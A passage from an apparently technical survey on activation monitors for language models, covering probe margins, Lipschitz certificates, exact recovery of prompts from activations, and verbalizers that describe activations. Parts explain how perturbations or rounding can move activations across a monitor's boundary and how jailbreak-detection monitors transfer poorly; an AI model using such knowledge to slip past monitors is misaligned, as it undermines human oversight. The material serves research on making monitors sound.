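The proof covers only the final layer, whereas monitors often use middle layers. Some perturbations also aren't arbitrary, even though the coordinates are. An attacker who can only change the text gets the same scores in any coordinates, so the choice of coordinates doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. The effect of rounding changes with the coordinates because rounding acts on the stored numbers. A distance to the boundary is informative only when it is measured in units that suit the source of the perturbations.

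The condition number matters directly when moving a set of probes from one model to another, because the transfer involves an inversion. Lee and Kondor's bound on the transfer error has in its denominator the smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix formed by stacking the probes' weight vectors. Two near-duplicate probes make this value tiny. For example, two weight vectors of equal length at an angle of 1 degree have a condition number of about 115. Lee and Kondor used 11 probes with a condition number of about 5.8 to transfer monitors from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without new labels. The chance that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one barely changed for sentiment, at 0.97, but fell from 0.97 to 0.67 for jailbreak attempts, so good conditioning didn't guarantee a good transfer.

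### When are there enough training examples?

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a criterion for whether a probe is stable under resampling of its training data. Let Γ be the average of the matrix hhᵀ over all texts, and let Γ̂ be the same average over n training examples. The eigenvalues of Γ are the mean squared sizes of the activations along its eigenvectors. The analysis considers a probe that uses only the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and compares two numbers:

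- the eigengap, which is the kth largest eigenvalue of Γ minus the next one;
- the estimation error Δ, which is the largest singular value of Γ̂ − Γ.

The criterion is that Δ should be smaller than the eigengap. According to Huang's theorem, the sine of the angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most Δ divided by the gap, and a power of the same ratio limits how often the probe disagrees with the best linear probe in the true subspace. Since Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√n, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to keep this ratio the same.

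The theorem assumes that the activations have bounded length or light tails, that the eigengap is positive, and that few scores lie close to zero. It also assumes that the top k eigenvectors are the ones that matter for the task. In the two-number example, with the origin midway between the means, the top eigenvector is almost exactly the broad direction and the gap is about 1.25. The criterion with k = 1 is easy to meet, but a probe restricted to that eigenvector is only 69% accurate. The criterion guarantees nothing about the 76% probe, which depends on the narrow direction.

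The stated bound is also too optimistic by a factor of up to 2. Suppose Γ has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 along two axes, and the training sample gives 0.9 and 1.1 along the same axes. Then Δ is 0.6 and the gap is 1, so the criterion holds, but the top eigenvector has switched from one axis to the other, the largest possible error. Requiring Δ to be less than half the gap rules this out.

Huang tested the criterion only on synthetic data, using 100 to 1,000 examples from Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions. The probe became unreliable with fewer than about 500 examples, where Δ approached the gap. For real models, Huang suggests estimating Δ by splitting the training set in half and comparing Γ̂ between the halves. The criterion is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a probe that fails it may still be stable.

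### From the activation back to the input

So far the perturbation has acted on the activation itself. Suppose instead that it acts on the token vectors at the model's input, and that the part of the network below the probe has Lipschitz constant L. An input change of length r then moves the activation by at most Lr and the score by at most ‖w‖Lr. The classification cannot change within a radius of

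|w·h + b| / (‖w‖L).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call such a radius a certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking*. It guarantees that the output is stable, but the output may still be wrong. If a monitor misses an attack, it also misses every variant within the radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to more than two classes, using the margin between the highest-scoring class and each other class.

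Without a value for L, a large margin is weak evidence that a verdict is stable. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 in its output scores, but a change of length 0.07 to the image reduced it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its classification under any change shorter than 0.24.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable in general, but the product of the layers' constants is always an upper bound. This product grows exponentially with depth. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.5, the bound is 1.5³², or about 430,000, and an activation at a distance of 1 from the probe's boundary has a certified input radius of about 0.000002. Residual connections make such growth hard to avoid. Each layer's output is added to its input, so the layer can double the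 difference between two inputs even if its own computation never enlarges it. For 32 such layers, the bound is 2³², or more than 4 billion.

The product of the layer constants often greatly overestimates the network's sensitivity, because it is exact only if each layer's most sensitive direction lines up with the next one's. For example, if odd layers multiply the first of two numbers by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and even layers do the reverse, then each consecutive pair of layers multiplies both numbers by 0.75. After 32 layers, the network has shrunk every difference by a factor of about 100, but the product of the layer constants is about 430,000.

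Certifying only the end of the network avoids most of the product. *WARP* (2026) does this for transformers that classify text. It adjusts a late layer until chosen examples have a minimum margin, then uses the norms of the last two weight matrices to compute a safe radius around their internal representations. The radius is usable, but like a probe's margin, it applies to changes in an internal vector, not in the text.

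### Why attention has no global constant

For attention, even the Lipschitz constant of a single layer is a problem, because the layer multiplies its inputs by one another. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions. The weights come from dot products between vectors, which the softmax function converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax is not the cause of the problem, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that it at least halves any difference between its inputs.

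The simplest case has one number per token and sets all learned matrices to 1. Let the three tokens be R, −R and x, and consider the output at the third position. When x = 0, all three dot products are zero, the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts weight from −R to R, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. No single Lipschitz constant covers every R. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved the general result for inputs of unlimited size and designed an alternative that uses distances instead of dot products and has a Lipschitz constant.

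*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the token vectors in real inputs are bounded in norm, since a finite vocabulary has only finitely many of them. For vectors inside a ball of fixed radius, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, which grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. A bound for texts of 10,000 tokens could therefore be ten times the bound for texts of 100 tokens. Such bounds are still too large to be useful when multiplied over dozens of layers.

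Bounds for particular inputs can be much smaller. In the three-token example, the output is sensitive because the attention is spread evenly over very different values. If nearly all the attention fell on R, a small change in x would have almost no effect. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter local bound that depends on how the attention is distributed, in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. But a local bound is a guarantee only if it holds throughout the region the certificate covers, and a derivative measured at one input doesn't establish that.

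### What certified networks can do in 2026

Researchers can also train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant, rather than bounding the constant of an existing one. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They limited the largest singular value of every weight matrix, removed the normalization layers, and replaced the residual sum with a weighted average. A model with a constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough for their model to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

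That bound is useless as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model is fragile. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. The experiment shows that worst-case bounds of this kind are very loose, and that tightening them has so far reduced a language model's accuracy by nearly half.

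Image classifiers have done better. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks of up to 2 billion parameters that don't use attention. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so all singular values equal 1 and their product over the layers is also 1. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, one model classified 57.0% of test images correctly, and 41.2% were certified as both correct and stable within a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. These radii are small. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 is equivalent to changing every color value by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. As with the regularized probe, increasing the safe distance reduced ordinary accuracy.

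Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii. They also warn that a mathematically valid certificate can fail in software. In one demonstration, flaws in a published certifier led it to certify 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set as robust, even though many attacks succeeded within the stated radius.

Randomized smoothing works with any existing classifier. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the majority vote. With two classes and a winning share of p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this is about 1.16. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing imposes a Lipschitz constant that depends only on σ. The guarantee is probabilistic because p is estimated.

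Smoothing a linear probe at the activation achieves nothing. The noise changes the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the resulting radius is |w·h + b|/‖w‖, the same distance that a single division gives without smoothing. To cover the layers below the probe, the noise has to be added at the model's input, and the whole model has to run again for every noisy copy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that this takes hundreds to thousands of runs per input, which would cancel the compute savings that probes offer.

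For text, a certificate in terms of token vectors may also cover no other text of the same length, because its radius can be smaller than the distance between the closest two token vectors. Measuring distance in edits makes more sense. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsLev, which trains text classifiers whose scores change by at most 1 for each character inserted, deleted or replaced. LipsLev applies to convolutional networks, not transformers, and a guarantee that covers a few edits is better suited to typing errors than to a complete rewording.

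A monitor can also abstain when an activation's score is close to the boundary. If a perturbation of length at most ε moves an activation across the boundary, the new score is at most ‖w‖ε in absolute value, so sending every activation with a score that small for review catches all successful perturbations up to that length. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers, using local estimates of the Lipschitz constant. On one small network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the test, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. But false alarms can be frequent. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of ordinary images, which fell to 32.2% after the researchers trained the classifier on attacked images.

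The false-alarm rate depends on the weights in the same way as the margin does. To catch every perturbation of the activation up to length 0.01, the unregularized two-number probe would have to refer 42% of ordinary cases for review. With λ = 0.01, it would refer about 1%.

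## Theorems and tests on exact recovery of text from activations

Exact recovery requires an activation to preserve every token of a text, not just the one property that a probe detects. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for an idealized transformer, even the activation at the last token is unique to its prompt. They also built an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly from the activations at all positions. How useful both results are in practice depends on how far apart the activations of different prompts are, and for some prompts they differ by less than rounding error.

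### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

The theorem, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, covers transformers that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that training starts from random parameters whose distribution has a density, such as a Gaussian, and takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, no two different prompts then have the same activations at the last token. The proof is for the final layer, but it also applies to any earlier layer, because the layers up to that point form a shorter transformer.

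Nikolaou and colleagues begin with two fixed prompts s and s′ and ask which parameter values θ make them collide. If r(s; θ) is the last-token activation for prompt s, the collisions are the points where

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

equals zero. Each operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are real-analytic as well, and therefore so is h. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.

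It remains to find one θ at which the two activations differ. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can set all the layers' weights to zero. The last activation is then the last token's vector plus its position vector, and we can choose these vectors so that the sums differ for the two prompts. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, we can set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the information there to the last position. So h is not zero everywhere, and random parameters produce a collision with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.

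Training could still cause a collision if a gradient step mapped a whole region of parameter values onto a set of measure zero. For example, if the loss is θ²/2 and the step size is exactly 1, a single step moves every θ to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out such a collapse by studying the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how the step changes volumes. The determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all parameters are zero. It can therefore be zero only on a set of measure zero, so the parameters still have a density after every step.

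The argument is about exact equality and gives no minimum distance between activations. Suppose a model with a single parameter θ gives one prompt the activation θ and another the activation θ². The two activations are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the probability that they are equal is zero, but the probability that they are within 0.01 of each other is 1.5%.

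### Where the assumptions fail

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from activations to output probabilities, but also notes that real parameters and activations have finite precision. The volume argument then fails because the possible parameter values form a finite grid. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the argument also doesn't cover training with gradient clipping, weight clipping or low-precision updates, which are all common.

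Finite precision guarantees that some long prompts collide. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length reaches about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token activation. Nearly all the prompts in this count are gibberish, though, and the count doesn't show which ones collide.

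The proof also relies on a separate vector for each position, which GPT-2 has. Llama and Mistral models instead encode position only through the attention weights. If a prompt for such a model consists of one token repeated, with nothing before it, attention averages identical vectors, and the weights don't affect the result. Every position then has the same activation in every layer, so one copy of the token and two copies collide exactly, for all parameter values. The special start token that usually precedes a prompt removes this collision, but the proof still needs a different construction for these models. Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for two outcomes at each layer: either some prompts collide for every choice of parameters, or, for almost every choice, none do.

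### Recovering a prompt token by token

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. It finds one token at a time, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 it can recover a six-token sentence in at most 768,000 single-token tests, instead of searching through about 4 × 10³⁰ possible sentences.

SIPIT uses derivatives to decide which tokens to test first. At each position it proceeds as follows:

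1. Put an arbitrary vector in the place of the unknown token's vector.
2. Compute the resulting activation, and move the vector in the direction that brings this activation closer to the observed one.
3. Run the model with the untried token whose vector is nearest.
4. Accept the token if its activation is within a set tolerance of the observed one. Otherwise return to step 2.

The derivatives affect only the order of the tests. In the worst case, SIPIT goes through the whole vocabulary.

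Suppose the observed activations contain errors. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that two different tokens produce at the current position, given the tokens before it. Recovery is guaranteed if the error is smaller than Δ/2 and the tolerance lies between the error and Δ/2. For example, with Δ = 0.2, an error of 0.08 and a tolerance of 0.09, the correct token passes the test. Every other token fails because its activation is at least 0.12 from the observed one. The condition must hold at every position, because one wrong token changes the activations that SIPIT computes for all later positions. Since Δ is unknown in advance, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or calibrating it on known texts.

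On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens (90 meaningful sentences and 10 random token strings). It needed 28 seconds per prompt on average, while testing tokens in random order took more than an hour. It also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens with perfect accuracy from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to the 4-bit format FP4. On average it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

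The FP4 result is better evidence that compressed models map different prompts to different activations than that recovery is robust to noise, as Nikolaou and colleagues present it. Compressed weights define a slightly different model, and they introduce an error only if the search uses different weights from the model that produced the activations. The paper gives no measured error to compare with Δ/2.

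### When the search fails

The correct token can be hard to find even when it is unique. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also inverted GPT-2 Small using its activations at every position, but their method optimizes a continuous vector for up to a fixed number of steps before choosing a token. It then tests the tokens nearest to that vector and, if none reproduces the activation, selects the nearest one.

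| Setting, on 10-token web texts | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| 600 steps, 100 candidate tokens | 35.0% |
| 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidate tokens | 66.9% |
| 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidate tokens | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84% in 2,000 steps. When they ran both methods on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and was 27 to 47 times faster.

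These failures don't contradict the theorem, since the correct token would have passed the test if the method had tried it. Most involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors of such tokens lie close together, so a small residual error in the optimized vector leaves it nearest to the wrong token. But common tokens also have more opportunities to fail, and the reported counts don't correct for that.

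One wrong token causes a mismatch at every later position. By the end of a 10-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones, so someone without the original text can tell whether the recovery worked. A separation this large depends on error-free activations, because noise would produce a mismatch even for the correct text.

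### One activation or all of them

According to the theorem, the last activation alone determines the prompt. But SIPIT needs the activations at all positions, because it confirms each token before moving on to the next. It can't do this with only the last activation, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, mistakenly describes SIPIT as working from a single activation, but his experiments show how much the number of activations affects recovery. He trained networks to reconstruct 32-token passages from activations in the middle of GPT-2 Small. With one activation per token, the network recovered 94% of passages exactly and 99.8% of tokens. A network that received only the last activation recovered no passage exactly and got 7.8% of tokens right, even with 500,000 training examples.

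This doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better decoder might recover more text from one activation. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much text a decoder can approximately recover from the last token's activation alone, but no one has yet matched SIPIT's exact recovery using only that activation.

### How close different prompts come

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that different inputs in a finite dataset are almost guaranteed to have different activations when those activations have thousands of dimensions. It therefore calls a model invertible only if finding and computing the inverse is feasible. This definition does not specify how much error the inverse can tolerate, which depends on the distances between activations.

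Nikolaou and colleagues measured these distances for 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources. In every model they tested, none of the about 5 billion pairs agreed to within about one part in 100,000, the threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token activations were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. (Another table in the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer.) The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, and often one had a few extra line breaks at the end.

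The calculation below compares these distances with the rounding noise that Khatri measured, typically 0.5% to 1.3% of an activation's length. For each layer, the last column gives the activation length at which this noise would reach half the smallest distance.

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Smallest distance | Half of it | Length at which noise of 1.3% or 0.5% reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.04 or 0.1 |
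| Middle | 0.129 | 0.065 | 5 or 13 |
| Last | 0.620 | 0.31 | 24 or 62 |

Activations at the first layer can exceed the lengths in the table. In another test, on arithmetic prompts with different punctuation, Nikolaou and colleagues found that every pair of first-layer activations was at least 0.789 apart, so at least one activation in each pair must be longer than 0.39. Noise of 0.5% would move such an activation by about 0.002, which is four times the safe amount for the closest pair. Rounding errors accumulate through the layers, so the noise at the first layer may be smaller than Khatri's figures. But just storing numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 introduces an error of about 0.15%, or 0.0006 for this activation, which is still slightly too large. At the middle and last layers, whether the noise is too large depends on the actual lengths, which von Strauss finds increase with depth.

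Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing from the activation. This is true in exact arithmetic, but in practice a distinction that moves the activation by less than the noise is effectively lost to the probe.

The test on 100,000 prompts also doesn't measure Δ, which compares different next tokens after the same text. Nikolaou and colleagues came closer when they appended every vocabulary token to each of 10 prompts with especially similar activations. They again found no collisions, in more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3-1B. Some tokens may still be hard to tell apart. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, *TIDE* (2026) found pairs of tokens that could replace each other in a sentence with little effect on the activations until the last few layers. It attributes this to rare tokens whose vectors received too little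 training.

### Margins, quantization and long prompts

Von Strauss defines the margin of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their activations. If every activation moves by less than half the margin, they all stay distinct. This limit is exact, because moving the closest two activations toward each other by half the margin each makes them coincide.

He measured last-token activations for 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages, in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. To reduce the influence of outliers, he reported the nearest-neighbor distance that 99% of prompts exceeded instead of the smallest distance. In a small GPT-2 model that he trained, this distance was about 20% of the average activation length. Half of that distance is 8 to 20 times as large as the rounding noise in Khatri's tests. If other models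 have similar margins, rounding threatens the uniqueness of only a small minority of prompts.

Von Strauss also rounded the stored activations to coarser grids. He found no collisions in any model at 16 or 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. If the grid has spacing δ, rounding moves each of the d numbers in an activation by at most δ/2, and the whole activation by at most √d × δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if δ is smaller than the margin divided by √d, where √d is 64 for this model. The spacing was 17 times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

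His grid was crude because the largest number in a layer set the spacing for all activations in that layer. Practical 4-bit formats usually adapt the spacing to smaller groups of numbers. Also, compressing a model's weights, rather than its activations, doesn't force nearby activations onto the same grid point. When Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the weights of three models to 4 bits, the smallest distance between activations at the last layer increased by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

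To relate distances between activations to differences between texts, von Strauss uses the co-Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of equally long prompts, of

(distance between the activations) / (number of positions at which the tokens differ).

If two prompts differ at two positions and their activations are 0.6 apart, the ratio of activation distance to differing positions is 0.3. A small lower bound on this ratio means that some edits barely change the activation. Von Strauss estimated the bound from 50,000 random pairs per layer, using the value that 99% of the ratios exceeded, and found that it tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. He concludes that models separate hard pairs less well in longer contexts.

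Much of this decline may come from how the estimate is defined. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position, so the estimate divides the distance between their activations by nearly 512. If activations stayed equally far apart at all lengths, the estimate would still fall by a factor of about 32. The margins, which involve no such division, changed little with length. Testing whether long contexts hide small edits would require pairs of long prompts that differ in only a few tokens.

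### Prompts that nearly collide

Repetition gives a clearer example of activations drawing together. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They proved that the two final activations become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance.

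A simple average shows how rounding can make different inputs indistinguishable. The average of a zero followed by 50 ones is 0.9804, and with 51 ones it is 0.9808, but bfloat16 rounds both to the same value. Barbero and colleagues found that when a prompt to the language model Gemma 7B repeated one digit about 50 times, adding one more repetition changed the final activations by close to the smallest difference the number format can represent. When the digits varied, the activations converged more slowly. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

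This is compatible with the uniqueness theorem, which allows two different activations to be extremely close. If rounding removes the difference between two prompts, a monitor that probes only the last activation can't tell them apart. Access to the activations at all positions makes the task easier, because one of the prompts has one more activation than the other.

### How much noise recovery survives

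Errors below Δ/2 guarantee recovery, but this condition is often far stricter than necessary because it covers errors that point directly at the nearest wrong token. A random error in thousands of dimensions usually has only a small component in that direction. An algorithm that picks the nearest candidate, rather than the first one within a tolerance, can therefore often succeed with random errors much larger than Δ/2.

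Bell tested this with networks trained on noisy activations. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every activation value lowered exact recovery of 32-token passages from 94% to 22.6%, but the network still got 95.3% of the tokens right. If errors at different positions were independent, the network would recover about 21% of passages perfectly at that accuracy. Most of the drop in exact recovery thus reflects the difficulty of getting all 32 tokens right.

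Noise was much more effective when Bell made it largest in the numbers that have the least influence on the model's output. The network then recovered no passages and only 1.1% of tokens. The two kinds of noise also differed in total size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

A shorter list of candidates makes recovery easier, as the theory of conditional stability predicts. Bell gave an attacker a single noisy last-token activation, the statistics of the noise, and a list containing the right passage and 50,000 others. He tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise, and found none in which the model kept its top prediction at least half the time while the attacker identified the right passage at most half the time.

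## Trained decoders that describe activations in words

A procedure like SIPIT recovers the exact text behind an activation, but it doesn't show which features of the text strongly affect the activation and which barely affect it. Some trained decoders address this by generating many texts whose activations are close to the observed one, so that people can see what the texts have in common. Others, called verbalizers, describe the activation in words or answer questions about it. Verbalizers are easier to use, but they can add plausible details that the activation doesn't support.

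### Sampling inputs with similar activations

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, identify the information in an activation with the set of inputs that produce similar activations. For an observed activation z, this set contains every input x with

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε,

where f is the representation map, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. In the language of inverse problems, it is the feasible set for noise of size ε. If a property is the same throughout the set, the activation preserves it at that resolution. If a property varies freely within the set, the activation doesn't distinguish its values.

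Listing the whole set is impractical for long inputs, so Huang and colleagues train a small transformer to generate inputs from activations. They get varied samples by making the generation more random and adding noise to the activation. They run each sample through the original model and measure the distance between its activation and the target activation, so every sample they accept belongs to the set. The decoder could still miss whole groups of inputs, which would make the activation look more informative than it is. They checked for this in one task by enumerating inputs.

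Their simplest example is a two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. They examined its activations for a string with three g's. After the first attention step, all the samples still had "g" as the letter to count, but two strings with four g's were closer to the original than one of the strings with three, so a small error could confuse the two counts. After the next feed-forward layer, only strings with three g's were within the threshold, which means this layer had stretched the differences between counts. In the second layer, at the position where the model predicts the count, strings with three c's or three m's were also within the threshold. The count is easy to recover from this activation, but recovering the letter would require magnifying very small differences.

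The result depends on the choice of distance. For the counting model, Huang and colleagues divide the ordinary distance by the length of z, because activation lengths vary between layers. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, they use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. They set ε to 0.1 in both cases, but this allows much larger differences under cosine distance. Two vectors of equal length can then be about 26 degrees apart, with a gap between them of 45% of their length, compared with 10% under the first measure.

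Huang and colleagues chose thresholds at which the samples revealed a coherent concept. Such thresholds are reasonable for generating hypotheses, but they don't show which distinctions noise would erase. The rounding noise that Khatri measured was about 1% of an activation's length, so a probe might reliably detect a property that varies freely within these much larger sets. To evaluate a monitor, we would instead set ε to the expected size of the perturbations.

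Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, turn the inspection of samples into a number. They allow the weight of an input to fall off smoothly with distance, and they choose a feature f that has a definite value for every input. One example is the name that should come next in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The feature consistency rate is the average, over inputs x̂ in a dataset, of

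Pr(f(x) = f(x̂)), with x sampled near the activation of x̂.

If "Mary" is also the correct completion for 90 of 100 samples near the activation for this sentence, the sentence contributes 0.9 to the average. Luo and colleagues computed the rate for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had linked the five highest-scoring heads to predicting the name.

A high rate means little without a baseline. If 95% of inputs share one value of a feature and 5% share another, two random inputs agree 90.5% of the time, so the rate would be that high even if the activation carried no information about the feature. The rate also depends on ε and on the range of inputs that the decoder can generate, which Luo and colleagues restrict to one task at a time. Their decoder makes sampling more efficient, since on average 3.5% of its samples fell outside the threshold, compared with 10.2% for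 InversionView. It worked on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Training a verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation as part of its prompt. The simplest methods, such as Patchscopes, insert the activation into an unmodified model and ask it to describe or complete something. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations. A training prompt might contain activations from a film review, followed by a question about whether the review is positive. Their roughly one million examples also include questions about the target model's instructions and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations.

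Their verbalizer rescales each activation v to match the vector h already at its position in the prompt, and then adds the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

This removes the activation's length. Doubling an activation could change a linear probe's verdict, but it would make no difference to this verbalizer.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer together with a second model, the reconstructor, which converts descriptions back into activations. Training has two stages:

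1. Claude summarizes snippets of text, with an emphasis on what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that give a small squared error, while the reconstructor trains to reduce the same error.

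A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original writing style, because nothing else in the second stage requires the descriptions to be readable. The autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so the typical reconstruction error is 45% to 63% of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

Several variants followed in 2026. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one decoder to explain activations from different models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the source text from a single activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, which people can inspect to see whether an error arose before or during the answering step. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the verbalizer both activations from 28 layers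 and a summary of earlier positions.

### How a decoder fills in missing detail

A decoder that learns from examples approximates

p(text | activation) ∝ p(activation | text) × p(text).

The first factor on the right-hand side measures how well a text fits the activation. The second is the prior, which reflects how common such texts were in training. When many texts fit about equally well, the prior largely determines the output. The decoder therefore acts as a regularizer whose assumptions nobody has written down.

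Suppose the prior makes pizza 20 times as likely as ramen to be the favorite food of someone called Maria, while the activation favors ramen by 3 to 1. The decoder should then answer "pizza" 20 times out of 23, or 87%. This is the right balance if Maria resembles the people in the training data. But a reader who sees "pizza" can't tell that the activation favored ramen.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony held on March 9, 2002, and hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbalizer might report only that an awards ceremony took place, much as truncated SVD drops weak components, or it might give a specific but wrong date or host. They list the decoder's prior as one possible source of such errors, along with limited training data and a poor match between the activations and the decoder.

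InversionView guards against invented content by running its samples through the original model, so the limits that Iagaru and colleagues proved for consistent methods are relevant to the samples it accepts. An autoencoder's reconstructor is a much weaker check. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can also identify the activation if the reconstructor has learned which activations go with it.

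An experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument. For the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance even though 99.3% of its claims were wrong, while one trained on ordinary summaries explained 70%. This may be partly because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which is especially useful for reconstruction. Even the ordinary autoencoder's accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, but while 64% of its claims about themes were correct, only 24% of its claims about details were.

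In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in an autoencoder's descriptions with false alternatives and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements of specific claims had a detectable effect. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes were also only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic, so many of the details seem to be missing from the activation and to come from the prior instead.

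### Where do correct answers come from?

A verbalizer can also give correct answers without revealing anything new about the target model. It might recover the input text from the activation, or recognize a name and draw on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed tests to separate these explanations. They used 8-billion-parameter Llama and Ministral models with Patchscopes and LIT, the question-answering method that Activation Oracles extend.

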